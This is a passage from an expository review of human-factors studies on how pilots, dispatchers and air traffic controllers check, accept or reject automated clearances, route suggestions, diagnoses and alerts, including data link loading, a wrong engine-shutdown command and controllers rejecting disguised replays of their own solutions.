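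Olson wants automation to show what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. It should draw attention to changes through colour, brightness or sound, especially when the pilot would otherwise have to open another page to see them. For the runway change, a message could list the deleted limits before the pilot presses execute, so that the pilot would not have to predict the deletion to find it. Designers would have to use such messages sparingly, because pilots who see one after every routine entry may learn to dismiss them.

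He also recommends graphics where a pilot has to combine several numbers to judge a descent path. One example is a vertical situation display, which shows the path from the side. The experiment offers little direct support for this, because it compared graphic with text displays and the dissertation's abstract doesn't list display design among the factors that contributed to poor detection. However, those displays showed data link messages. A picture of the clearance may not reveal much about what the flight management computer will delete, whereas a picture of the resulting path could show that the aircraft no longer levels off where it should.

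Olson describes a more ambitious idea, an "agenda manager" developed by Cha and Funk that infers pilots' goals from what they say and do and compares them with the automation's goals. When the two differ, it can identify a possible misunderstanding. By 2001 it had been only partly successful. It would also have to infer some goals that pilots rarely state, such as keeping the limits they already have.

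Olson recommends procedures that give pilots enough time to program and monitor the automation, and that concentrate on catching errors while pilots are entering instructions, because monitoring afterwards is often ineffective. Since a second pilot tends to share the first pilot's understanding, he also suggests involving other people in the system, such as controllers and dispatchers (the airline staff who plan and follow flights from the ground). This would probably work better for goal conflicts than for implementation conflicts, because a controller can recognise an impossible altitude in a clearance but needs information from the aircraft to know that its computer has deleted a limit.

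Olson proposes training pilots on desktop simulators with scenarios that expose the automation's limitations. Time in a full simulator is scarce and expensive, and airlines often assume that pilots will learn these limitations on the job. This training addresses inert knowledge more directly than a lecture does, because pilots have to recall the rule while making the entry. It might also help pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours, if Olson is right about why they did badly.

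The experiment shows where these measures are needed but not how well they work, because it did not compare marked with unmarked deletions or trained with untrained pilots. A follow-up could give pilots the same runway change with and without a list of deleted limits, under both long and short deadlines. If poor feedback is the main problem, the list should help even pilots who don't know about the deletion. If hurried pilots still miss the deletion, better feedback won't be enough, and they will need more time before they are asked to consent.

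## Data link clearances loaded with one button

Olson found that automatic loading made pilots less likely to notice a "descent" to a higher altitude, yet airlines and regulators wanted loading partly for safety, because a pilot who retypes a route can mistype it. In trials at Memphis and Newark, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sent revised departure clearances that crews could load straight into the flight management computer. The FAA expected this to make airport operations faster and more efficient, according to AINonline's *UPS Launches Data Comm Trial Newark Liberty* (2013). In Aviation Today's *NextGen Data Comm Facilitates Digital DCL*, Josh Kendrick of FedEx, which took part in the trials, argues that fully loadable clearances eliminate the human errors of voice communication. *En Route Data Communications* (Willems, Hah and Schulz, 2010) reports an FAA laboratory experiment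 in which controllers had less work when an aircraft's data link was integrated with its flight computers.

But retyping also makes the pilot read the clearance. To enter "direct Hartford, direct Boston, cross Boston at 7,000 feet", a pilot has to take in each item, type it and see it appear on the screen. Loading with one button doesn't require this reading, but it also spares the pilot from hunting for keys, which distracts from thinking about whether the route makes sense. Loading could therefore make faults harder or easier to catch.

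### Unacceptable clearances sent on purpose

Hahn and Hansman (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Effects of Automation on Pilot Situational Awareness*, tested this directly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Nine airline pilots qualified on the Boeing 757 and 767 each flew ten simulated descents towards airports in the north-eastern United States. Each descent included five clearance changes, two of them faulty. One sent the aircraft into bad weather, and the other contained a routing fault, such as a runway that did not exist at the destination or a starting point from the approach to a different runway. The clearances came by voice, as text or as a picture on the flight displays. In some descents the pilot loaded the change with two keystrokes, and in others typed it.

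Pilots caught 96 per cent of the 83 clearances into weather but only 55 per cent of 52 routing faults. Hahn and Hansman left out another 28 routings that sent the aircraft in an illogical direction, because controllers often issue such routings legitimately to space out traffic. One pilot said crews flying into New York "expect anything".

Pilots caught nearly all the weather faults whether they loaded the clearance or typed it. They caught 64 per cent of the routing faults when loading and 42 per cent when typing, which is the opposite of what happened with the unexpected climb in the 757 experiment. Hahn and Hansman suggest that typing took attention pilots could otherwise have given to the consequences of the clearance. They had started with the idea that awareness depends on how many times a pilot reviews a clearance, but came to think that the kind of review matters more.

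The difference was not statistically significant. Judging from the percentages, there were roughly 30 routing faults with loading and 20 with typing, so the difference is only four or five catches. The comparison was also uneven, because half of the typing conditions used voice delivery, against a third of the loading conditions, and pilots caught fewer routing faults by voice than with the picture. The simulator's keyboard had a different layout from the real one, which probably made typing more distracting than it is in an aircraft.

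The test also had far more faults than a normal flight. Two in five clearances were faulty, which gave pilots good reason to examine all of them. And because Hahn and Hansman scored only the faulty clearances, a pilot who simply became more willing to refuse clearances would have seemed better at spotting faults.

Two other experiments are closer to the 757 result, but neither is conclusive. Hahn and Hansman describe an earlier MIT test by Chandra, in which six pilots received 60 faulty clearances and seemed to do worse with the most automated arrangement. That arrangement always included graphics and never included a readback (repeating the clearance to the controller), so loading may not have been the cause. In *An Investigation of Flight Deck Data Link in the Terminal Area*, Martin, Dulchinos and colleagues (2013) cite a 1996 thesis by Logsdon as evidence that crews may be less likely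 to detect erroneous items when they load a message than when they type it.

The results may differ because the experiments used different faults. Typing an altitude makes a pilot look closely at one number, which may be enough to expose a clearance to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft. Typing the names of two points on a route doesn't reveal that they lead to the wrong runway. To notice that, the pilot has to consider the whole route, and typing leaves less time to do so. If this is right, typing should help pilots catch a fault in a single value, and loading should help them catch a fault in the plan. An experiment could test this by planting both kinds of fault and having each pilot load half the clearances and type the rest. Until then, Olson's finding is good evidence about one important kind of fault, but it doesn't show that loading weakens checking in general.

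### Knowing enough to refuse

The largest difference in Hahn and Hansman's results was between weather and routing, and it had little to do with loading. Pilots could see storms on their own radar. When the new route appeared on the same display as the weather, they caught every clearance into a storm at first glance, compared with 52 per cent with text and 56 per cent with voice. They couldn't see the traffic that might explain an odd route, so they could mistake a bad routing for a controller's sensible response to it.

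Farley (1999), in *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Shared Information*, describes this as an informal division of authority. Crews usually have better weather information and controllers have better traffic information, and each tends to defer to the other where the other knows more. Farley cites a 1992 study by Midkiff and Hansman in which pilots questioned controllers more readily when they knew their own information was at least as good. Deferring to a controller who knows more is reasonable, but it means the pilot's consent adds little.

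Data link could show traffic to pilots and weather to controllers. Farley tested whether the two sides would then cooperate or argue by having six pilots and six controllers negotiate route changes in a simulator. Both groups became more aware of the situation and were willing to work together. The experiment was small and exploratory, but it suggests that pilots can be given the means to question a route without every clearance becoming a dispute.

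### How long crews take to answer

Martin and colleagues found that crews took significantly longer to answer loadable data link messages than other data link messages. The opposite might be expected if loading encouraged pilots to approve without looking. Ten crews flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator into San Francisco, receiving about 16 clearances on each of six flights. They took an average of 34.2 seconds to answer data link messages and 4.0 seconds to answer by voice.

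Martin and colleagues suggest that crews may have checked loadable messages more carefully because they were relying on the automation. Crews also had to work out which parts of a clearance would load, since often only some did. The first explanation would favour management by consent, while the second would mean that loading had added a task. Response times alone can't distinguish between these explanations, and the clearances contained no planted faults to test how carefully crews checked them.

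In a smaller study, *Human factors investigation of manual and loadable data comm messages in NextGen* (Letsu-Dake, Ball and Pepitone, 2013), five Boeing 777 crews took about as long with loadable clearances as with manual ones. The average was 36.7 seconds, excluding outliers. The crews used the load function only 74 per cent of the time when it was available, and one of the study's recommendations was to make loadable messages easier to recognise.

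In a 2008 NASA simulation, Mueller and Lozito studied what crews do once they object to a clearance. Crews could negotiate any clearance they thought inefficient, impossible or impractical, such as a climb that the aircraft was too heavy to make. Cardosi and Lennertz (2022), in *Flightcrew Human Factors in Message Complexity and Clearance Negotiation*, report that crews answered nearly all clearances within two minutes and that fewer than 5 per cent switched to voice to negotiate. Crews can therefore refuse by data link when they have two minutes to spare, but they may not have that long when approaching a turn or a runway.

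### Instructions that interrupt other work

Clearances often arrive while pilots are busy with something else. In *Effects of Modality on Interrupted Flight Deck Performance*, Latorella had 14 airline pilots fly approaches in a simulator resembling a Boeing 737. As the pilots prepared to descend, a controller interrupted them with an instruction to enter an approach into the flight management computer. The instruction came by voice or as text, while the pilot was either listening to recorded airport information or reading a status page. The table gives averages.

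| Task interrupted | Instruction | Seconds to acknowledge | Further seconds before starting | Errors in entering the approach | Errors in the descent procedure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Listening | Voice | 11.9 | 12.0 | 0.14 | 0.96 |
| Listening | Text | 14.7 | 23.7 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Reading | Voice | 7.9 | 10.2 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Reading | Text | 9.9 | 11.0 | 0.11 | 0.21 |

Spoken instructions disrupted the rest of the procedure most when the pilot was already listening to something. Written instructions were less disruptive, probably because they stayed on the screen until the pilot was ready. But pilots who were listening to something when a written instruction arrived waited almost 24 seconds after acknowledging it before they began to carry it out.

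That delay matters because a controller who receives the acknowledgement may assume the change is under way. Loading could make entering the approach quicker and typing errors less likely, but the pilot would still have to return to the interrupted task and remember what was left to check. Latorella planted no faulty instructions, so the errors in the table are slips in carrying out correct ones.

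### When only part of the clearance loads

In service, one button often loads less than the whole clearance. Cardosi and Lennertz review a 2001 survey of 318 Boeing 747-400 pilots who had used data link over the South Pacific. Of the 90 who had received loadable messages, 36 per cent found it moderately difficult or difficult to predict which parts would load. About a fifth of pilots who had received clearances with several elements had overlooked part of one at least once. The equipment has changed since then, but pilots still report problems. OPSGROUP's *CPDLC Gotcha* (2023) is a post about an FAA safety alert on data link clearance errors, and one pilot commented there that a load prompt had not loaded the new departure route.

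In Olson and Sarter's terms, a partial load is an implementation conflict in which the automation does less than the pilot expects. One US crew noticed such a failure before take-off. When they pressed the button to load a revised departure, the computer kept the old one and showed a gap in the route, according to In Flight USA. The pilot then entered the new departure by hand but left out a segment containing three points. Both pilots missed the omission when they verified the route, according to *Callback 443* (2016), a bulletin from NASA's confidential Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). They found out in flight, when the controller asked whether they were heading for one of the missing points.

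The same bulletin describes a crew who thought their revised clearance was identical to the route they had filed and did not load it. A controller soon told them they were off course. The crew had read the message but missed the change, so a better load function would have helped only if it also marked what was new.

More recent reports show similar errors. In ASRS's *CPDLC Domestic Operational Issues* (2023), one captain reported that the crew had misread the cleared altitude in a departure message and flown to the wrong one. Another crew received three messages in less than two minutes during arrival. They followed the new route and descended as instructed, but never sent the acknowledgement. Cardosi and Lennertz quote the opposite case, in which a crew replied that they would comply with a new route and then flew the old one.

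Cardosi and Lennertz also review the North Atlantic figures for 2020. Of 133 reported deviations and prevented deviations, 24 involved crews who flew, or were about to fly, the route they had planned instead of the one the controller had cleared. Controllers caught 19 of the 24 before the aircraft left its cleared route, which shows how much the system depends on a check after the pilot has consented. Another seven events involved confusion over data link route messages. The 24 were not all data link cases, and the counts can't be turned into an error rate without knowing how many clearances crews handled correctly.

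Clearances that include a delayed action are especially prone to error. For example, a message may tell a crew to start climbing at one time and reach the new altitude by a later time. Crews tend to overlook the start time and climb at once. This error is more likely by data link than by voice, where the controller can stress the start time. Martin and colleagues also found more questions and communication errors when a clearance included something to do later.

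### What the second pilot adds

Both pilots can hear a clearance at the same moment when it comes by voice radio, but not when it comes by data link. In *Flight Crew Cooperation during live Controller-Pilot Datalink Communication trials*, Goteman and Dekker observed ten Boeing 737 flights using data link in northern Europe. The pilots had no special procedure for the new system, but on eight of the flights the one handling communications read messages aloud before replying. Some waited to reply until the other pilot had set the new altitude.

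In *Data Communications Human Factors*, Baker, DiMare and Boehm-Davis (2013) compared three ways of reading a message, using 18 pairs of pilots in a desktop simulator. In the first, the pilot monitoring, who handles communications, read the message aloud. In the second, the pilot monitoring read it aloud and then the pilot flying read it silently. In the third, both pilots read it silently, one after the other. Response times did not differ significantly. Most pilots preferred the second method, but they often read at the same time, which left nobody looking up.

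Baker and colleagues observed eight misreadings. Two occurred when both pilots had read the message silently, and the pilot monitoring corrected them when the crew discussed it. The researchers therefore recommended that both pilots read silently first and that one then read the clearance aloud for the other to confirm. Reading silently first gives the second pilot a chance to interpret the message independently before hearing the other pilot's reading.

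Airline procedures vary, but a crew can combine this with loading as follows:

1. The pilot monitoring opens the message, and each pilot reads every page silently while the other watches the aircraft.
2. One pilot reads the clearance aloud and the other confirms it, or they query it with the controller.
3. They load what will load and type in the rest.
4. They compare the new route with the message point by point, including altitude and speed limits.
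5. They accept the clearance and execute the change.

A crew that compares before accepting can still refuse the clearance if the computer reveals a problem. But the check can only catch errors in what the crew compares. The two pilots who missed the omitted segment had done a route verification together. Baker and colleagues also saw crews misunderstand an instruction to adjust speed and then, after passing a point, descend. The crews thought both changes should wait until after the point. A second pilot helps more with one person's slip than with wording that misleads both.

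Sometimes neither pilot can detect a problem by reading the message. In September 2017 a communications fault kept an instruction to climb from reaching an Alaska Airlines crew. Aviation Week's *Countering Incorrect Flight Data in Flight, Part 3* recounts that after a reset, the equipment delivered the instruction on the next flight as if it were new. That crew accepted it and climbed. Both pilots could have read the altitude carefully and confirmed it without learning that the message was old. A latency monitor is designed to detect old messages by checking how long they took to arrive.

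## Flight crews and dispatchers given a wrong recommendation

Pilots can ask a controller to explain a clearance they doubt, but when a computer plans a new route or diagnoses a failing engine, they often see only the answer and have to work out the reasons themselves. Researchers have tested how well pilots do this when faced with storms, ice, engine failures, emergency landings and collision alerts.

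In most of these experiments the computer could not act on its own. The pilots chose a plan or carried out the advice by hand, so they weren't strictly working under management by consent. But they had to make the same judgement as someone approving an action, and usually had longer to change their minds. A pilot who follows bad advice through several manual steps would probably also approve it with one keypress.

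### A route between two storms

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave 30 airline pilots a program for changing an aircraft's route in flight. Ten pilots used each of three versions:

- **Sketching only:** the pilot drew routes by clicking points on a map, and the program calculated altitudes, fuel and arrival times.
- **Route on request:** the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain, then ask for the shortest route within them.
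- **Automatic suggestion:** the pilot had both tools, but a computer-generated route with no forecast turbulence or rain was on the screen from the start.

All the pilots worked through the same four flights in the same order. They chose routes but did not fly them.

The poor recommendation came on the third flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio. Thunderstorms were scattered over a large area, and some rose higher than the aircraft could climb. The automatic version proposed an eastern route through a gap between two severe storms. The storms could easily have grown and merged, but the program did not account for this because it treated the forecast as certain. A western route was better, although it had some turbulence.

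The table gives the number of pilots out of ten.

| | Sketching only | Route on request | Automatic suggestion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Chose the poor route on flight 3** | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Plotted routes in more than one direction, flight 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Flight 2 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Flight 3 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Flight 4 | 6 | 5 | 9 |

Layton and colleagues report no significance test for the choice of the poor route, and the groups are small. If the version made no difference, a gap at least as wide as four against one would appear about 30 per cent of the time. The counts alone are weak evidence that the suggestion misled anyone. The pilots' comments while they worked are more informative because they show how the pilots reached their decisions.

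The counts also show no clear difference between pilots who saw a route at the start and those who asked for one later, since the two groups differed by only one pilot. Having to build a route by hand may matter more than when the computer offers one.

### Checks that could not find the fault

Some of the pilots who accepted the eastern route had checked alternatives first. On the third flight, nine of the ten pilots with automatic suggestions plotted routes in more than one direction, significantly more than in the other groups. This probably overstates their effort a little, because they started with one route on the screen and needed to add only one more. Still, several of them plotted the better western route but rejected it because the forecast showed moderate turbulence in the last third of the flight. They saw no other option and went back to the computer's suggestion.

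One of these pilots turned down the western route because of turbulence forecast up to 29,000 feet. A pilot using the version that gave routes on request found turbulence on a similar route and planned that leg at a higher altitude. The first pilot said afterwards that the western route was better than the one he had chosen.

Turbulence was a poor way to compare the two routes because the program had searched for a route with no forecast turbulence, so its suggestion was almost certain to do well. The risk was that the forecast was wrong, and the pilots couldn't discover that by looking at more of it. In effect, they repeated the computer's check instead of making one it had left out.

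The first flight, from Portland to the Chicago area, shows how drawing a route could prompt a better check. The computer's route passed north of a line of storms, and 18 of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the program took it. Most looked at it on a map of the whole country and decided it was fine. The pilots who had to sketch their own route zoomed in to choose each leg. At one point they had to decide whether to turn south or continue farther north first. Seeing how close the southern leg came to the forecast storms led them to consider that the storms might move. Six of the ten chose a more cautious route than the computer's, and only two chose the same one.

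Layton and colleagues considered both routes reasonable, so the pilots who accepted the suggestion on this flight made no error. But they had examined the suggestion less closely, which could be dangerous when a suggestion is bad.

The researchers had predicted that automatic suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but had not realised that this would affect the first flight. They admitted that, as designers, they had overlooked the same thing as the pilots.

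For this reason they thought "overreliance" was too shallow an explanation. It implies that pilots should trust the computer less, but a distrustful pilot could still check the wrong thing. Olson and Sarter's 757 pilots had a similar problem with deleted altitude limits, because confirming the new runway did not reveal the deletion.

### What the suggestions saved

On the second flight, four of the ten pilots who drew their own routes went south of a storm, into headwinds, while 19 of the other 20 pilots went north. The southern routes took about 8 minutes longer and used about 3 per cent more fuel. Three of the ten never looked at the wind display.

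On the third flight, one of them went east around the entire storm and used 24 per cent more fuel than the western route required. Another chose the poor eastern route without a suggestion from the computer. He chose his route one point at a time, turned east early to avoid some nearby storms and never compared the whole route with a western one. Afterwards, he too said the western route was better.

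The pilots chose only acceptable plans on the other three flights, with or without a suggestion. On the fourth, a northern route past an isolated storm saved about 3 minutes and 2 per cent of the fuel, but the storm was moving north. Seven pilots with automatic suggestions went north, compared with five in each of the other groups. This difference was not significant, and the pilots who went south had a sensible reason. Counting their choices as wrongful rejections would penalise them for being more cautious than the program.

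The order of the flights may have affected the results, because the pilots received two good suggestions before the bad one. They might have been more suspicious of the bad one if it had come first. The order does resemble normal use, where most suggestions are good.

### Airline dispatchers

Dispatchers plan routes more often than pilots do, so they might be better at spotting a poor one. A companion study, *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, repeated the experiment with 27 dispatchers. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) combined evidence from 27 dispatchers and 30 pilots in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*. They concluded that a suggestion shown early in a person's analysis can influence how that person assesses the situation and evaluates the alternatives.

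That is more serious than favouring one route. A dispatcher who assesses the storm independently can use that assessment to judge the computer's suggestion, but if the suggestion has already shaped the assessment, the two will tend to agree whether or not the suggestion is sound.

Both papers describe 30 pilots using three versions of the same kind of planning tool, so their pilot results are probably not independent, and the main new evidence comes from the dispatchers.

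Dispatchers now receive suggestions from AI tools in their daily work. In a six-month trial at Alaska Airlines that began in mid-2020, they accepted 32 per cent of the routes suggested by a program called Flyways, according to Aerospace America. It is hard to tell whether they were right to refuse the rest. Many of those routes may have been safe and slightly faster, or the dispatchers may have known of something that made them impractical.

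Flyways can send a suggestion while the dispatcher is already planning the route, so the dispatcher has a plan to compare it with, unlike the pilots who saw a computer-generated route at the start. This might partly explain the low acceptance rate, although the tasks and tools are too different for a direct comparison.

### Commands and diagnoses

A pilot can see on a map what a proposed route would avoid. An instruction such as "shut down engine 2" gives the pilot much less to check, especially if it comes without the evidence for the diagnosis.

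In Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment, wrong commands hurt pilots' performance more than wrong reports of where the ice was. The location mattered because wing and tail stalls need different responses, and the wrong response can make the stall worse. The pilot should lower the nose and add power if ice on the wings causes the stall, but generally has to pull back on the controls and retract the flaps if the ice is on the tail.

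The pilots had to respond to the ice themselves, so this too was advice and not an automated action awaiting approval. A pilot who sees a command can simply follow it, but one who sees "ice on the tail" still has to choose a response that fits the diagnosis and may notice that the aircraft isn't behaving as expected.

How reliable an aid has to be depends on the harm it does when it is wrong. Let g be the improvement in performance when the aid is right and l the loss when it is wrong, both measured against having no aid. If the aid is right with probability p, it helps on average when

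pg > (1 − p)l, or p > l / (g + l).

Suppose a correct command or diagnosis produces 10 more successful recoveries per 100 encounters, while a wrong command causes 30 more failures and a wrong diagnosis 15. To do more good than harm, the command display must be right more than 75 per cent of the time and the diagnostic display more than 60 per cent. Most aids in service would comfortably exceed both figures. The difference matters most in unusual conditions, where an aid may be much less reliable than its overall record suggests.

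### Shutting down the good engine

*Techniques For Improving Pilot Recovery From System Failures* (Pritchett, 2001) tested a wrong command in a US Army helicopter simulator. Twelve pilots dealt with 14 failures, with an extra display that gave anything from a general warning to recovery instructions. The display could not control the helicopter. The pilots decided what to do, and an experimenter in the second seat carried out their orders.

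In the last failure, engine 1 was losing power while engine 2 kept the helicopter flying. The display wrongly indicated a broken drive shaft in engine 2 and instructed the pilot to shut that engine down.

Five pilots disregarded the instruction and followed the correct procedure. Four shut down the good engine without confirming the diagnosis and crashed. Two reduced power on the good engine or set it to idle, then realised that the instruments didn't fit the diagnosis and recovered. The last pilot also reduced power but "could not resolve the conflict" and landed without taking further action.

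All 12 pilots had responded correctly to a similar loss of power in the other engine earlier in the session, so they knew how to handle the failure. Flying experience did not explain who followed the bad instruction, since pilots in each category had a similar spread of total flight time.

To a pilot who checked only engine speed, the wrong diagnosis would have seemed right, because engine 1 would show the lower speed in either failure. The torque readings, which show how much turning force each engine delivers, could distinguish the two failures because they produce opposite torque patterns.

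The failure just before this one may also have encouraged trust, because the display correctly gave pilots information they couldn't get from their other instruments, and following it prevented an incident. Minutes later they had to recognise that the same display was wrong. Pritchett's result may therefore overstate how much pilots would trust an aid with a mixed record.

The pilots' opinions of the display partly fit the icing results. They found it more helpful as it went from a general warning to a detailed diagnosis, but no more helpful when it added the implications of the failure or told them how to recover. When it gave recovery instructions, fewer pilots said it sped up their decisions and more said it slowed them down. They may have spent the extra time checking the instructions. Pritchett couldn't confirm this with response times, because it was too hard to tell when each response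 began.

### Ready-made plans for an emergency landing

Pritchett's second experiment compared three ways for a crew to plan a safe path to the runway after dealing with a failure. Twelve airline pilots used paper charts alone, charts with a program that predicted the result of any plan they entered, or charts with a program that already contained a workable plan. They had 15 minutes to plan, then flew a simulated Boeing 747-400 by hand.

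When the pilots had to enter the plan themselves, they reported a higher workload while planning and took longer to land than with the other two methods. Following the plans they built in the program prolonged the flight, because these were on average 1.5 minutes longer than the ready-made ones. Pritchett concluded that a practical aid has to suggest a plan and not just check the pilot's own.

The delay is an argument against always making people work out an answer before they see the computer's. A pilot with smoke in the cabin has little time to spare, even for a better understanding of the plan. But part of the delay may have come from typing a long series of turns, descents and speed changes into an unfamiliar program, so a quick sketch of the intended route might keep some of the benefit and take less time.

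Pilots did not land significantly sooner with the ready-made plans than with charts alone. They could ignore or change the plans, and sometimes did. The plans stayed within every published speed limit, but pilots facing a fire or medical emergency were often willing to exceed the speed limits for extending the flaps. A pilot might therefore reject a sound plan because it was too slow for the emergency.

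In six of the 72 flights, the pilot failed to settle onto the correct path to the runway in time. Four of the six involved rapid descents in urgent emergencies, and none of those four pilots followed a plan from the program. Some of them may have had only paper charts, so the result doesn't show that all four wrongly rejected good plans.

Pritchett also included one flight on which the program was wrong. The damaged aircraft turned poorly to the left, but the program's model assumed it turned poorly to the right. Of the four pilots who appeared to follow the program's path, three overshot the line leading to the runway, compared with two of the other eight. This is only weak evidence that the error caused harm, because there were just twelve pilots and they chose whether to follow the program.

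It reveals a weakness in having the pilot plan first. A pilot could enter a plan and then rely on the faulty model to predict how the aircraft would fly it, so the computer's mistake would still affect the check.

### Choosing another airport

A failure or bad weather may force a crew to divert to another airport. Reitsma's (2025) doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Elevated Levels of Automation for Aircraft System & Flight Plan Management*, tested two ways of helping crews in this situation, partly in response to proposals to fly airliners with fewer pilots.

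One system was an automated checklist. After a failure, the pilot could order it to carry out a series of steps, or review the steps and do them by hand. Of all the experiments here, this comes closest to management by consent, although one approval covered several actions. Reitsma estimated that a system could automate 39 per cent of checklist items, and the time saved in the experiment roughly matched that estimate.

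With the automated checklist, the pilots made decisions comparable to those they made with the ordinary one, so the automation did not appear to harm their choice of what to do next. With either version, however, they sometimes made decisions without fully understanding certain hazards or operating rules. Whether pilots would notice an automated checklist taking a wrong step is a separate question.

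The second aid showed how failures and weather affected the available routes and airports. It gathered and analysed the information but did not recommend an airport, leaving the choice to the pilot. Reitsma tested it with 32 airline pilots in four scenarios. The pilots became more involved in replanning and made better-informed decisions, but did not necessarily decide faster.

Part of the improvement came from showing dangerous weather areas on the map instead of describing them by coordinates in coded warnings. Pilots using the existing displays misread some of the codes and so overlooked usable options.

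But the new displays also coloured airports and airspace to show which had problems, and some pilots avoided these places without fully understanding why. Reitsma saw this as a sign of over-reliance and of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. A pilot may rule out a good airport because its colour is wrong, or think an airport is safe because the system has missed a problem there.

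This complicates the icing result, because showing information is not always safer than giving a command. A display can have so much of the interpretation built into it that pilots treat it as a recommendation. Colouring a whole airport as unsuitable, instead of showing that a runway is closed, comes close to making the decision for the pilot.

Reitsma recommended training pilots to question the displays or verify particular sources, but warned that the extra work could cancel the time saved by automating the checklist. If it does, the automation may still improve safety, but it won't make up for a missing pilot.

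### What pilots want from an AI adviser

Zhang, Liu and Hußmann interviewed four experienced pilots about future AI systems for *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit* and found similar concerns. The pilots could imagine AI helping to diagnose errors or suggest options in complicated situations. They worried most that it would fail to understand a changing situation and leave them to dismiss unsuitable suggestions when they were already busy.

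The pilots wanted explanations most when a suggestion differed from what they expected. One wanted to know why it differed, so as to decide whether to accept or overrule it. A pilot can notice such a difference only if they have a view of the situation before seeing the suggestion.

The pilots also said that when they work through an ordinary checklist, they expect each action to produce a particular response from the aircraft, and look for that response before moving on. If it doesn't appear, they know the checklist may not fit the problem. An AI system that proposed a complete solution would give them fewer chances to make these checks.

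Zhang and colleagues interviewed only four people, three of them test pilots who had previously flown fighters. The interviewees' comments help explain how a pilot might judge an AI recommendation, but not how often airline pilots would accept a bad one or how long they would take. Reitsma's experiment is better evidence of how pilots behave, although its pilots responded to colours on a map rather than an AI system's choice of airport.

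### Refusing collision alerts

Pilots can also trust a computer's advice too little. Pritchett and Hansman (1997), in *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands During Closely Spaced Parallel Approaches*, studied aircraft landing side by side on parallel runways. If one aircraft turns towards the other, the second crew has very little time to get out of the way. An alerting system can work out an avoidance manoeuvre, but the pilot has to fly it.

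In the first simulator experiment, pilots delayed following the command or departed from it in more than 40 per cent of cases, and they avoided collisions less successfully when they did. This figure includes pilots who climbed too late or too gently, as well as any who refused outright. Collision-avoidance systems of the time assumed that the pilot would respond within five seconds and then pull up at a set rate, so even a pilot who agreed with the command could reduce its benefit by hesitating.

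Pritchett and Hansman cite a 1993 survey in which pilots reported deliberately not following the commanded manoeuvre in 24.7 per cent of the cases where their collision-avoidance system gave alerts and commands. Some of those decisions may have been right, for example if the pilot could see the other aircraft and knew it was no threat. But these systems can coordinate the manoeuvres of two aircraft, telling one to climb and the other to descend, so a pilot who does something else may disrupt a plan that depends on both aircraft.

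A second experiment suggested one reason for the disagreements. Participants used different criteria from the automatic systems to decide when and how to react. A pilot who checks an alert by asking "would I have reacted now?" may therefore answer no even when the alert is correct.

In a third experiment, Pritchett and Hansman showed participants the criteria behind the alerts on the traffic display, and their reactions became more consistent. Participants could see which boundary the other aircraft had crossed to trigger the alarm. This could help pilots reject fewer correct alerts without asking them to trust the system blindly. More consistent reactions are not necessarily better, though. If the criteria are poor, showing them could lead everyone to make the same mistake, unless it also helps pilots recognise that the criteria don't fit the situation.

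### Who should answer first

These experiments give some reason to let people assess a situation before they see the computer's answer, because the answer can influence what they look for. Layton's pilots compared routes on turbulence, which the program had already taken into account, and a pilot who glanced at the engine speeds in Pritchett's helicopter could have found apparent support for the wrong diagnosis. Someone who looks at the weather or the instruments first is more likely to notice evidence that doesn't fit the computer's answer.

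The evidence that the timing of a suggestion matters is still indirect. The pilots in Layton's experiment who had to sketch their own routes never saw a suggestion from the computer, so the comparison can't separate the effect of seeing a suggestion early from the effect of seeing one at all. To isolate the timing, every pilot would have to receive the same suggestion, half of them at the start and half after choosing a provisional route. Some of the suggestions should be good, to test whether pilots become attached to their own routes and reject sound alternatives.

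That attachment is dangerous. Pritchett and Hansman found that a pilot's judgement can differ from an alerting system's, and that pilots who departed from the system's commands did worse on average. Thinking first might therefore lead people to reject more proposals, both good and bad, without making them better at telling the two apart.

Layton and colleagues suggested a compromise in which the program would show the best route on each side of a storm and let the pilot choose. The pilot would avoid most of the work of drawing routes but would still have a reason to compare them. They also proposed a warning when a route came too close to a developing storm, a risk the pilots in their study had failed to consider. They recognised that pilots might fixate on the routes offered and overlook a better one, or fail to notice that all of them were bad.

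Crews can sometimes set aside the computer's advice and reconsider the problem for themselves. In 2010 an engine on a Qantas Airbus A380 broke apart after take-off from Singapore and damaged many other systems. As Mosier and colleagues recount, the aircraft's electronic alerts repeatedly directed the crew to the same actions, even as a fuel leak put the aircraft further out of balance. The pilots stopped working through the list and asked what was still functioning, which gave them a workable plan, and they landed safely. They had spent more than 90 minutes responding to the alerts, far longer than a pilot has when another aircraft is turning towards them.

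## Controllers who rejected their own solutions

People sometimes refuse sound advice because they would have done something else. If that were the only reason, they would accept advice that matched their own solution. *Will Controllers Accept a Machine That Thinks Like They Think?* (Hilburn, Westin and Borst, 2014) describes a test of whether air traffic controllers do, run as part of a European research project called MUFASA. The researchers recorded how 16 controllers resolved a set of traffic conflicts, then showed them their own solutions as if a machine had produced them. The controllers rejected about a quarter of these.

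Every solution was safe and workable, so these were wrongful rejections, the opposite of the missed faults in Olson and Sarter's experiment.

### How the researchers disguised the replays

Westin's (2017) doctoral thesis at Delft, *Strategic Conformance*, describes the experiment in detail. The controllers worked at Shannon in Ireland and averaged only 2.5 years in the job. Three were trainees near the end of their on-the-job training.

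In the first week, the controllers worked without advice. Each run lasted two minutes, with traffic moving at four times its real speed. They had to direct aircraft to their exit points and keep them apart. Each run contained one planted conflict between two aircraft. All the aircraft flew at the same altitude, so the controllers could only turn them or change their speed.

The researchers made 16 runs from four basic scenarios, each with its own traffic conflict. They rotated each scenario on the screen to make four versions and renamed the entry and exit points. Other aircraft and a running performance score helped keep the controllers from noticing the repetition.

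The researchers then spent two weeks turning the recordings into resolution advisories, and the controllers returned in the fourth week. In interviews afterwards, the controllers said they had not recognised their own solutions.

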